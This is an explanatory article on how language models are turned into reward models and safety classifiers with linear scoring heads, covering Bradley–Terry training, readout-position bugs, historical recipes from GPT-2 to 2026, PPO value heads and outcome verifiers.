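# Reward models and safety classifiers as decoders with a scoring head

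## What is a decoder with a scoring head?

A decoder with a scoring head is a language model that returns a number instead of text. It replaces only the final step of an ordinary text-generating model, which would choose the next word, with a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a score. AI developers use such models mainly as reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones, and as guard classifiers, which label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Developers usually make both by adapting an existing language model, and much of the scorer's ability comes from that original model.

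### How a decoder processes a text

Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with about eight billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), is a convenient example because several public reward models and safety classifiers build on it. It first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, according to the configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models; Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) rounds this to 128,000. A lookup table turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the vectors then pass through 32 layers.

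In each layer, attention brings information from other positions into each position's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the vector at one position as a stream to which every layer adds its output, so its length stays the same from bottom to top. Engineers call this vector the hidden state at that position. Scoring normally uses a hidden state from the last layer. At that layer, a text of 500 tokens has 500 hidden states, each with 4,096 numbers.

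An attention layer computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for every position it may draw on. The dot product of the query with each key gives one number. A softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by their total. The layer then multiplies each position's "value" vector by its weight and adds up the results.

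Llama is a decoder, meaning a transformer (the general name for this layered design) in which each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. The restriction is needed because the model learns by predicting each next token, which would be trivial if it could use that token as input. To enforce this, the network sets the comparison number for every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. *Language Modeling, Transformers*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, shows this for "The cat sat on the mat". The row of comparisons for the first word has one usable entry, the second row has two, and only the row for "mat" has all six.

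In a decoder, only the last position's hidden state can depend on the whole text. A pair of example sentences from Jurafsky and Martin shows this, though they use it to make a different point. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" means the chicken, but replacing "tired" with "wide" makes "it" mean the road. A decoder computes the same hidden state at "it" in both cases because the text up to that point is the same, so any score taken there would also be the same. Likewise, if an answer is harmless until its final sentence, a score taken before that sentence can't reflect the harm.

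When the model generates text, its layers pass a hidden state to the language-model head, a matrix with one row of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the matrix by the hidden state gives 128,256 logits, which are unbounded scores, and a softmax turns them into a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

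### Replacing the head

A scoring head removes that matrix and puts a single vector w and a single number b in its place:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the readout position, the position from which the head takes its input. The head multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in h by the matching number in w, sums the products, and adds b. The old head has 4,096 × 128,256 weights, about 525 million, and the new one has 4,097.

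Replacing the head makes the model's files smaller. The developer Skywork published a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, in four weight files, the last of which is 117 MB. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct Files* also lists four for the chat model that Skywork started from, and the last is 1.1 GB. The difference of about a gigabyte is roughly what the old head's 525 million weights take up at two bytes each, while the new head takes up about eight kilobytes.

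In practice, the 4,097th weight, the bias b, is often absent. Hugging Face's software library has a ready-made class for this design, and a warning that a user posted in the forum thread *LlamaForSequenceClassification class and its results?* lists only "score.weight" as new and untrained, with no bias. Leaving out b matters little if the scores are only compared with each other, because a constant added to two scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

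A score of this kind is a logit. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), maps it to a number between 0 and 1, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes about 0.88. Whether this number can be read as a probability depends on the training loss. With a proper scoring rule, for instance, the expected loss is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. A head can also return several numbers. For k classes, w becomes a matrix with k columns, and a softmax over the k logits replaces the sigmoid.

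The head's 4,097 weights can tell a good answer from a bad one because the 32 layers before it have already processed the text, and w only picks out a direction in the space of hidden states. To find where in the network the preference appears, Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, applied the final w to the hidden states of earlier layers in the Skywork reward model, using about 695 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. On average, the gap between the two answers' scores reached half its final size only at 0.90 to 0.93 of the depth, around layer 29 or 30. In ArmoRM, a reward model of the same size that combines 19 separate scores, this happened earlier, between 0.64 and 0.78. These depths are a little hard to interpret, since earlier layers might represent the same preference along a direction other than w. Nadaf also found that the size of a component's contribution to the score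 did not predict the effect of swapping that component's output between the two answers.

Software usually processes many texts together and pads the shorter ones with meaningless tokens, so the last position may hold padding instead of the end of the text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives code that counts the real tokens in each text and takes the hidden state at the last of them. That token is often a special end-of-text marker.

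### Three ways to get a verdict out

Developers can get a score from a decoder in three ways, and adding a new linear head is the cleanest. The terms "reward model" and "classifier" can refer to a model that uses any of the three.

One alternative keeps the old language-model head and looks at only a few of its rows. Lecture slides from Stanford University (2025) turn sentiment analysis into next-word prediction this way: the model receives the text 'The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is:' and the question is which word it makes likely next. A developer can compare the logits for "positive" and "negative" and ignore the other 128,254. With u₁ and u₂ for the two rows of the matrix, the softmax over just these two words gives

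P(positive) = e^(u₁·h) / (e^(u₁·h) + e^(u₂·h)) = σ((u₁ − u₂)·h)

which is a linear scoring head with w = u₁ − u₂ and b = 0. The mathematics is the same as before. What differs is the origin of w, which here comes from the model's training on text, so the method gives usable scores before anyone has trained a classifier. The price is that the score now depends on how the prompt puts the question and on which two words stand for the answer. Llama Guard, Meta's series of safety classifiers, takes this route. In PaddleNLP's *Llama-Guard-3-8B Files* the last weight file still takes up 1.1 GB, as one would expect of a model that has kept its vocabulary.

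The other alternative is to let the model write its verdict in words and have a program extract the result. Skywork built a judge of this kind, Skywork-Critic, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same base as its reward model. Skywork-Critic compares two answers and generates text about which is better. Hugging Face lists the critic under text generation and the reward model under text classification. A model that writes its verdict can give reasons and work through a problem before deciding, which isn't possible with a single readout at the end of the input.

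### What fine-tuning changes

A new scoring head starts out as random numbers, so its first scores are meaningless. The developer adjusts w by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. The developer also decides how much of the rest of the model to train with w.

Training only the head and freezing everything else takes the least compute. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for a range of models to test what their hidden states contain. One task was to label answers harmful or harmless, with 12,215 training examples and 1,000 test examples. On top of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, the new head reached 80.4% accuracy with only a few thousand trained weights. This means that a good part of the information was already in the model's hidden states, in a form that a linear layer could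 use.

The same procedure reached 90.9% on top of GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model from the same family. Training the layers can therefore help considerably, but it can also lower scores on some tasks. UltraRM-13B, another reward model, scored 74.5% on helpfulness, compared with 61.3% for its baseline, the Llama 2 chat model, but only 54.5% on harmlessness, compared with the baseline's 78.1%. RM-Gemma-2B, a much smaller reward model, also scored exactly 54.5% on harmlessness, which suggests that in both cases the head had learned to give every answer the more common label. Training layers for one kind of judgement may make the information needed for another harder for the head to use.

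Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, are an intermediate option. The developer freezes a large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, adapters of rank 16 (the shorter dimension of B and A) add only 131,072 trainable weights. The method is also common outside scoring. *Instruction Finetuning LLaMA-3-8B Model Using LoRA for Financial Named Entity Recognition* (2026), for example, uses it to pick out names in financial texts.

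The third option is to train all eight billion weights together with the head. Huo and colleagues say this is the usual choice for reward models. According to Lambert, developers mostly go through the training data only once, because repeating it makes the model overfit.

### One pass or many

A forward pass is one run of the network from the input tokens to the output. Scoring an existing text takes a single forward pass, however long the text is, because all the tokens are known in advance and each layer can process every position at the same time. Engineers call this parallel processing the prefill. The scoring head then needs only 4,096 more multiplications to compute the score from the hidden state at the last position. Reading selected rows of the old head also takes one pass.

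Unlike reading, writing has to happen one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Suppose a judge model receives 500 tokens and writes a 200-token verdict. The prefill yields the first token, and each of the other 199 needs its own forward pass. The model stores the keys and values of earlier positions, so each of these passes handles only one new position, and the total arithmetic grows by only about 40%. But the passes run one after another, and each has to fetch all the weights from memory again (about 16 GB for a model of this size) to produce one token. These repeated fetches account for most of the extra waiting time.

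### Encoders, and the two uses

For years the standard tool for classifying text was an encoder, a transformer in which every position sees the whole text in both directions. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google researchers released in October 2018. An encoder's hidden state at "it" can include information from "tired", so a classification head does not have to use the last position, and in BERT it uses a special token at the start. A textbook chapter from Manning still teaches classification by fine-tuning BERT and a variant called RoBERTa to tell good film reviews from bad. OpenAI's original GPT, a decoder, came out slightly before BERT, in June 2018, according to the timeline in AI Engineer's *transformers and attention*, and its reported gains in language understanding came after training on labelled examples. Developers have since put most of their effort into decoders, so someone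 who wants a strong classifier can now start from one.

Flagging harm is a classification task. A guard classifier takes a user's prompt, alone or with the model's answer, and returns a score for how likely the text is to violate a policy. The operator blocks text that scores above a chosen threshold or sends it to a human reviewer. If the policy distinguishes several categories of harm, such as weapons or self-harm, the classifier may return a score for each.

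Grading answers is less definite, because no policy defines how good an explanation of cell biology is. In an example from Huo and colleagues, the reward model RM-Mistral-7B gives 1.23 to a short, correct answer about what mitochondria do and −0.92 to a long-winded, inaccurate one. Most reward models are trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, under which the difference between two scores predicts which answer a judge would prefer, while either score alone means little. Here the predicted probability that a judge would prefer the short answer is σ(1.23 + 0.92), or about 0.90. Developers can have a chatbot produce many answers to one prompt and keep the highest-scoring one, or they can use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot's weights so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

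## How is a language model turned into a reward model?

To build a reward model, a developer takes an existing language model, replaces its language-model head with a scoring head, and trains the result on pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one. Researchers at OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. Recipes from 2026 follow the same steps with newer base models, and sometimes use another AI model as the judge.

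### The starting model and the new head

The developer first picks a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) to start from. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a GPT-2 with 774 million weights, reasoning that a reward model needs to understand language. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from a model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta started from the chat model itself so that the reward model would have the same knowledge, since a reward model that lacks a fact can't distinguish a correct statement from a confident invention.

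The choice of base model can matter more than its size. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several base models for grading answers about images. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the better answer in 93.5% of cases on one image benchmark, against 83.7% for one built on InternVL3-8B. On RewardBench, which contains only text, the InternVL3 model did better, with 84.0% against 75.8%. The paper also concludes that larger models improve results little. That fits the image results, where going from 2 to 8 billion weights raised InternVL3's score from 83.0% to 83.7%, but the same increase in size added nine points on RewardBench.

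Stiennon and colleagues drew the new head's initial weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(d + 1), where d is the length of the hidden state. For d = 4,096, a typical weight is about 0.016. The network's final normalisation step gives the hidden state's entries a typical size of about 1, so the score, which is a sum of 4,096 products of weights and entries, starts small, with a variance of about 1. With much larger weights, the untrained model would assign a high probability to the wrong response in about half the pairs, and early training would have to correct this.

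Stiennon and colleagues found that the head's random starting weights and the order of the training examples both affected the trained reward model. They therefore trained each reward model with 3 to 10 different random seeds and kept the version that did best on validation data.

A developer who uses low-rank adapters has to treat the scoring head differently from the layers. An adapter makes a small change to a matrix that is already useful, but the scoring head starts with random weights. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) therefore train the layers of their reward models through adapters but the scoring head in full.

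### From a conversation to a score

Chat models receive a conversation as a single text, in which special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. This layout is called the chat template, and each model family has its own. A reward model based on a chat model normally reads the prompt and the answer in the same layout. Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier, simpler layout for Reddit posts, which gave the name of the subforum, the title, the post, and then the label "TL;DR:" followed by the summary to be scored.

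In Hugging Face's library, the whole construction takes a few lines:

```python
import torch.nn.functional as F
from transformers import AutoTokenizer, AutoModelForSequenceClassification

name = "Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(name, num_labels=1)
model.config.pad_token_id = tok.pad_token_id

def score(prompts, answers):
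    # format_chat applies the model's own chat template
    texts = [format_chat(p, a) for p, a in zip(prompts, answers)]
    batch = tok(texts, padding=True, add_special_tokens=False,
                return_tensors="pt")
    return model(**batch).logits.squeeze(-1)

loss = -F.logsigmoid(score(prompts, chosen) - score(prompts, rejected)).mean()
loss.backward()
```

Setting `num_labels=1` gives the model a head with a single output. The class finds the readout position in each row automatically. The last two lines compute the Bradley–Terry loss and its gradients. In *Reward Modeling*, Lambert describes this class as the usual way to implement a reward model and remarks that the loss is the simple part. Most of the difficulty is in preparing the data and feeding it to the model correctly.

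### Faults that leave the scores looking normal

Every position has a hidden state of the same length, so the head can compute a score from any of them. If the software uses the wrong position, it raises no error, and the score usually looks reasonable.

Suppose a batch contains one text of five tokens and one of eight, and the software adds three padding tokens after the shorter text. A program that reads the last column takes the shorter text's score from a padding token. That token comes after the answer and can attend to all of it, so the score may still rise and fall with the answer's quality. But training never adjusted the head for padding tokens, and the hidden state there may vary with the amount of padding. The same answer can then get different scores depending on which other texts are in the batch.

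Padding on the left causes a different problem. Lambert's code locates the last token by counting the real tokens and subtracting one, which works only when the padding follows the text. If the padding comes first, the five-token text occupies slots 3 to 7 (counting from 0), but the calculation gives slot 4, which holds the text's second token. In a real conversation, the head might take its input from a position inside the prompt, before the answer begins. Stiennon and colleagues put the padding first, so the right position in their layout is the last slot.

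Many models come without a padding token, and developers often reuse the end-of-text token for it. Code that looks for the last non-padding token will then skip the real end-of-text token and read the one before it. This does little harm if training and later use share the same code, but it causes problems when a developer trains with one library and serves the model with another that reads the real end-of-text token.

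The end marker can also be missing. The score is then read from a token such as the final full stop, which doesn't show whether the answer is over, and the head wasn't trained on that kind of hidden state. The marker can be lost when long inputs are cut to a maximum length, because many tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) cut from the end by default. The longest answers then lose their last sentences as well. When an input was too long, Stiennon and colleagues shortened the forum post and left the summary whole.

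Any other change to the template has similar effects. Some templates put a line break after the end marker, which makes the line break the last real token. If a hand-written template leaves it out, the model reads the score from the end marker instead. Some developers join the prompt and answer as plain text. Others add a second start-of-text token by accident, because both the template and the tokenizer supply one. The argument `add_special_tokens=False` in the code above prevents this duplication.

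Few published studies seem to measure how many points of accuracy are lost to such faults. If a fault shifts all scores by about the same amount, the ranking of answers stays the same and only decisions based on fixed thresholds are affected. A developer can easily check for faults by scoring a text alone and again in a batch with a much longer one. The two scores should agree up to rounding. Printing the token at the readout position reveals most faults that this check misses. The library's warning that the head's weights are new is harmless before training, but after training it means that the saved head failed to load and the scores are random.

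### Training on pairs

In each training step, the model scores the preferred and the rejected answer to the same prompt. Training uses only the difference between the two scores, so the model never has to learn whether a good answer to a hard question should score higher than a fair answer to an easy one. Scores are therefore much less reliable for comparing answers to different prompts than for comparing answers to the same prompt.

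The pairs can also be generated automatically. Haque and colleagues create rejected answers by cutting a good text off halfway, shuffling its sentences, or substituting a text that belongs to another prompt. These pairs take almost no effort to produce, but a model trained on them mainly learns to recognise three artificial defects.

Learning rates are low because training adjusts layers that already work. For a base model with seven billion weights, Zhang and colleagues tried four rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ and chose 3 × 10⁻⁶, with 128 pairs per batch.

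### From GPT-2 to Llama 2

Ziegler and colleagues had first tried asking people to rate texts with a number, but found that they couldn't do so consistently. They asked labelers to pick the best of four texts instead. If r₁ to r₄ are the four scores and the labeler picked text b, the loss is

loss = −log( e^(r_b) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄)) )

which becomes the Bradley–Terry loss when there are only two texts. They trained for a single epoch (one run through the data). During some runs they collected new labels as the text-writing model improved, and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a fresh random head on the original GPT-2.

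For stylistic tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the trained model's output to the original model's in 86% of cases. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 labels, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked accuracy by looking for copied text, and that the reward model had learned to favor copying as a result. On forum posts, the labelers had chosen the same text as the researchers only 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

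In response, Stiennon and colleagues supervised the labelers more closely in their 2020 project, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback. On a subset of comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. Labelers now chose between two summaries, with 64,832 comparisons in all, and the models had 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights. People preferred summaries from the smaller model, trained against its reward model, to human-written ones 61% of the time. For an ordinary fine-tuned model ten times its size, they preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 43% of the time. Dropping less confident labels or less reliable labelers did not improve the reward model.

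OpenAI then extended the method from summaries to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper. The largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion weights, but the reward model had only 6 billion. The researchers used a smaller reward model because it saved computation and because they had found that training one with 175 billion weights could be unstable.

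To collect more comparisons from each labeler, the researchers asked for a ranking of four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single run through the data, because each of the nine answers appeared in eight pairs and was effectively repeated. They solved this by keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same batch. The model then scores each of the nine answers once and uses those scores for all 36 comparisons. Processing the pairs one at a time would take 72 passes.

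The researchers also trained test versions on some labelers' choices and checked them on others'. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for new ones. Two labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, which limits how accurate any model can be. A perfect model would always predict the majority's choice, and the agreement rate implies that its accuracy would be between 73% and 84%. It would be 73% if labelers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if every pair divided them in the same proportion. So the reward model may have been close to the limit or more than ten points below it.

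For *Llama 2*, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict. Refusing a dangerous request, for example, is safe but gives the user nothing. Meta trained the safety model on its own safety comparisons and a public harmlessness dataset from the AI company Anthropic, mixed with helpfulness data at a ratio of 90 to 10. A single model trained mainly on helpfulness can lose information about harmlessness, as Huo and colleagues found in UltraRM-13B. The disadvantage of using two models is that every answer has to pass through two large networks.

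The zero point of a trained reward model is arbitrary, and most of these projects set it after training. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on texts from the original model. Stiennon and colleagues shifted them so that human-written summaries averaged 0, and the InstructGPT researchers did the same with answers written by labelers. Penalising the squared sum of the two scores in a pair can also hold the scores near zero during training. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, accuracy generally fell as the penalty grew.

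### A recipe from 2026

Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, trained reward models to judge whether advice about a social situation, such as how to behave as a guest, suits the relevant culture. Their method was close to the standard one. They started from Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, two open models from Alibaba, put a randomly initialised linear head on the last non-padding token, and trained all the weights. Inputs could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and computation was in BF16, a 16-bit number format.

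The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was given the relevant cultural norm and graded each answer from 1 to 5. Yuan and colleagues then paired answers to the same situation that had different grades. They kept at most eight pairs per situation so that situations with many answers wouldn't dominate. The 3,521 training situations therefore give at most 28,168 pairs, or about 880 updates per epoch.

| Reward model | Base model | Learning rate | Comparisons per batch | Epochs |
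|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774M | 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 (style), 32 (summaries) | 1 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3B | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 1 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 6.7B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 | 1 |
| Haque and colleagues | 70M to 410M | 10⁻⁵ | 16 per device | 2 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.6B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 | 2 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 4B | 10⁻⁵ | 32 | 2 |

Teams that trained two model sizes with separate settings used a lower learning rate for the larger model. The two recent recipes train for two epochs instead of the usually recommended one, though Haque and colleagues say they kept training short so that the model wouldn't learn brittle patterns.

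Before using the scores in reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues subtract the median score on a validation set, divide by an outlier-resistant measure of spread, and apply a sigmoid. This rescaling prevents a few extreme scores from dominating an update, and it is the only reason the reward lies between 0 and 1 like a probability.

In a test, the reward model picked the answer it scored highest out of 16. The 4B model's picks averaged a grade of 3.92 out of 5, compared with 3.60 for random picks and 3.71 for those of a general-purpose Skywork reward model of the same size. Since GPT-5.6 Sol supplied both the training grades and the test grades, part of this gain may come from learning how that particular model grades. On a sample of 100 answers, though, two human annotators agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol's grades about as well as they agreed with each other.

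### Larger heads

A linear head can only add up the entries of the hidden state with fixed weights. A two-layer head first computes a new vector from h, passes each entry through a nonlinear activation function φ, and only then takes a weighted sum:

score = w₂·φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Zhang and colleagues compared heads of one to five layers on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with about 200,000 training pairs. The activation functions were tanh and SiLU, which multiplies its input z by σ(z). The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly on two image benchmarks.

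| Layers | Activation | VL-Reward Bench | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| 2 | none | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| 2 | tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| 3 | SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 |

They conclude that two layers with SiLU are the best choice and a single linear layer the worst, but the four-layer head does worse than the single layer on VL-Reward Bench. Two layers without an activation function (the second row) can compute only what a single linear layer can, because the product of two matrices is another matrix. Yet this head scores 2.9 points higher on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, which must come from chance or from the course of training. The gain from SiLU is larger, at 5.3 and 5.8 points, so some of it is probably real. But accuracy then falls, falls again and rises as layers are added, which looks a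 lot like noise of several points, and Stiennon and colleagues had already found that the head's random initialization affects the result. Comparing the heads reliably would take several seeds for each.

The case for a large head is stronger when the layers below stay frozen, because training can then change only the head. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) wanted to grade the questions that reviewers ask about scientific papers. Experts had labelled 572 question-paper pairs on three yes-or-no attributes: whether the question takes effort to answer, cites evidence from the paper, and is grounded in the paper's content.

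Sharma and colleagues froze OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and pooled the hidden states of its last 50 tokens into one vector of 2,880 numbers. For each of three attributes, they trained a separate small transformer as a head on that vector. Each head cuts the vector into segments and processes them as if they were a short sequence of tokens, then predicts 0 or 1. The three predictions add up to a score from 0 to 3.

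With pooling, the transformer heads averaged 72% accuracy over the three attributes, compared with 67% for the best ordinary multilayer head. Without pooling, their accuracy fell to 69%. Training the 20-billion-weight model together with the heads raised accuracy only to 73%. Training the heads alone took less than half an hour on a single GPU, and they need about 300 MB of memory in use. With so few labelled examples, a gap of a point or two could easily be chance. The five-point gap between the two types of head is more convincing because the transformer heads were ahead in every comparable setting.

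### Several attributes in one model

Meta trained a whole model for each quality it wanted to score, but a single model can score several. It can have multiple heads, like IntelliAsk's three, or one linear head with several outputs. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward has the second kind, according to Nadaf, and so does ArmoRM, which produces 19 scores. All the outputs come from the same forward pass, so additional attributes add almost no computation. Each attribute needs its own labels, though, because an ordinary preference pair doesn't show whether the better answer was preferred for its accuracy or its tone.

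Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so something has to combine the 19 scores. In ArmoRM a small gating network looks at the prompt and sets the weights. If g_k is the weight for objective k and w_k its row in the head, then, leaving out constants,

score = Σ g_k (w_k·h) = (Σ g_k w_k)·h

This is still a linear head for any one prompt, but its direction changes from prompt to prompt. For example, it can give more weight to correctness for a question about code than for a request for a poem.

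Each reward model has its own scale, so scores from different models can't be compared directly. In Nadaf's tests, the average gap between a better and a worse answer was between 4.5 and 9.4 for the Skywork reward model, depending on the category, and between 0.02 and 0.10 for ArmoRM. ArmoRM's smaller gaps don't mean it is worse at ranking answers, since both models ranked the great majority of simple control pairs correctly.

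### What a linear head allows researchers to see

A linear head makes it possible to divide a score among the parts of the network. The last hidden state is the sum of the initial token vector h₀ and everything that the attention steps (a) and feed-forward networks (m) have added to it, so the head can be applied to each term separately:

score = w·h₀ + Σ (w·a + w·m) + b

where the sum runs over the layers. For a model with 32 layers this gives 65 contributions plus the constant. The split is exact if one treats the scaling in the final normalisation step as fixed for the text in question. The same method works on an ordinary language model, but there the researcher has to choose which of some hundred thousand tokens to ask about, while a reward model has only one output. A head with SiLU in the middle rules out such a clean division, which is a cost to set against its possible gain in accuracy.

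Nadaf built the software library reward-lens on this idea. A component's contribution can differ greatly from the effect of swapping its output between two answers. In one Skywork example, the last layer's feed-forward network made the largest contribution, 5.60, but swapping its output had almost no effect. Swapping the output of the first layer's feed-forward network changed the score by about 30. Across the 64 components of each example, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. These averages come from only three pairs of answers per model, so they show that the two measures can disagree but are weak evidence of how often they do.

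Nadaf's explanation is that parallel paths in the network compensate for a change in a late component, while everything depends on the early ones. The claim about early components is plausible, since swapping the first layer's output is close to giving the rest of the network the other answer as input. But compensation can't be the explanation for the last layer, because no later component exists that could compensate. A simpler possibility is that the last feed-forward network adds roughly the same amount to both answers' scores. It would then contribute a lot to each score but little to the difference between them.

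The fixed direction w also lets researchers test which concepts raise a reward model's score. Nadaf computed a hidden-state direction for each of six concepts, including agreement, verbosity, confidence and hedging, by contrasting texts that differ in that concept. All six pointed partly the same way as Skywork's w, with cosines between 0.25 and 0.34 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation). Adding a concept's direction to the hidden state raised the score linearly, but the slope was 2.8 to 3.0 times the cosine for every concept, so this test mostly repeats the first.

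Confidence and hedging both raise the score, which is also odd because they are near opposites. The six directions may share something more general, such as how full or bare the text is. This matters because Nadaf proposes, but has not tried, subtracting an unwanted concept such as verbosity from w and retraining the head. If the verbosity direction also contains part of what makes an answer good, the edit would remove that too.

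## How do value heads and step-by-step scorers differ from a reward head?

Value heads, outcome verifiers and process reward models can all use the same scoring layer as an ordinary reward model, but they differ in which positions they score and what the score means. An ordinary reward head is trained on preferences and scores an answer once, at the end. Value heads and outcome verifiers predict at every token how the answer will turn out, and process reward models judge each reasoning step.

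### The value head in PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a language model, the policy, so that its answers earn more reward. The policy writes an answer, and a reward model or an automatic checker gives it a reward R. PPO then makes the answer's tokens more likely if the reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. The expectation comes from the value head, which predicts the final reward before each token:

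V_t = w·h_t + b

Here h_t is the hidden state at the position just before token t, where a language-model head would choose that token.

A developer can attach the value head to the policy itself, next to the language-model head, which adds a few thousand weights. But training the value head then also changes the layers that the policy uses for writing. Stiennon and colleagues avoided this in their summarization project by giving the value head its own network, which started from the reward model's weights. Such a network, called a critic, is usually about as large as the policy, so it roughly doubles the memory needed for training (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*).

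The value head learns by squared error. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, describe a common setup in which the only reward comes at the end and every one of the T tokens has that reward as its target:

loss = (1/T) Σ (V_t − R)²

In a failed answer of 1,000 tokens, the target is 0 at every position, including those before anything went wrong. The head can still learn intermediate values, because answers with similar beginnings can end differently. If 60% of those answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the average squared error is lowest at V_t = 0.6.

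The prediction then serves as a baseline. In its simplest form, the advantage of token t is

A_t = R − V_t

If a correct answer earns 1, success where V_t was 0.95 gives an advantage of only 0.05, while success where V_t was 0.1 gives 0.9. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy. It doesn't bias them, because V_t depends only on the text before token t and not on which token the policy picks. PPO then maximizes the average over tokens of

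min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t)

where ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. Once ρ_t has moved further than ε in the direction that the advantage favors, the clipping removes any gain from moving it further.

Developers often replace R − V_t with generalized advantage estimation, which also uses the predictions after token t. Without discounting of later rewards, it is

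δ_t = V_{t+1} − V_t, or R − V_t for the last token

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and A_t is R − V_t again. With λ = 0, a token's advantage is the change in the prediction after that token. A lower λ reduces noise but lets the value head's errors into the update. In long answers, these errors enter even when λ is close to 1. The formulas in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) imply that with λ = 0.95 and 1,000 tokens, the full comparison with the actual outcome has a weight of about 10⁻²² at the first token. Some recent methods therefore move λ closer to 1 as answers get longer.

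### Outcome verifiers

An outcome verifier predicts whether a solution will reach the correct answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built one to pick the best of many attempts at a grade-school maths problem. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 7,500 problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and labelled each solution 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if not. They then trained a second model, in one pass over these roughly 750,000 solutions, to predict the label after every token.

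Cobbe and colleagues didn't add a new vector for the score. They reserved one special token in the vocabulary and used its logit. If u is that token's row in the language-model head, then

score_t = g(u·h_t) + c

where the gain g and the bias c are the only new weights. This is still a linear head, with w = gu and b = c. The other logits remain available for predicting text, and the verifier kept training on that task too, with the two losses simply added together. Verifiers trained on both tasks did better than verifiers trained only to score. Replacing the squared error with cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

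For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier ranked them. A generator with 6 billion weights, paired with a verifier of the same size, slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion weights that wrote a single solution. Accuracy improved with more solutions up to about 400 per problem, then fell, probably because a larger sample includes more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

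Cobbe and colleagues also trained a verifier that made a single prediction at the end of the solution. It learned faster at first but soon overfitted, and the token-by-token version overtook it. When they added dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, the end-only verifier performed similarly to the token-by-token version. So the extra predictions may help mainly by preventing overfitting.

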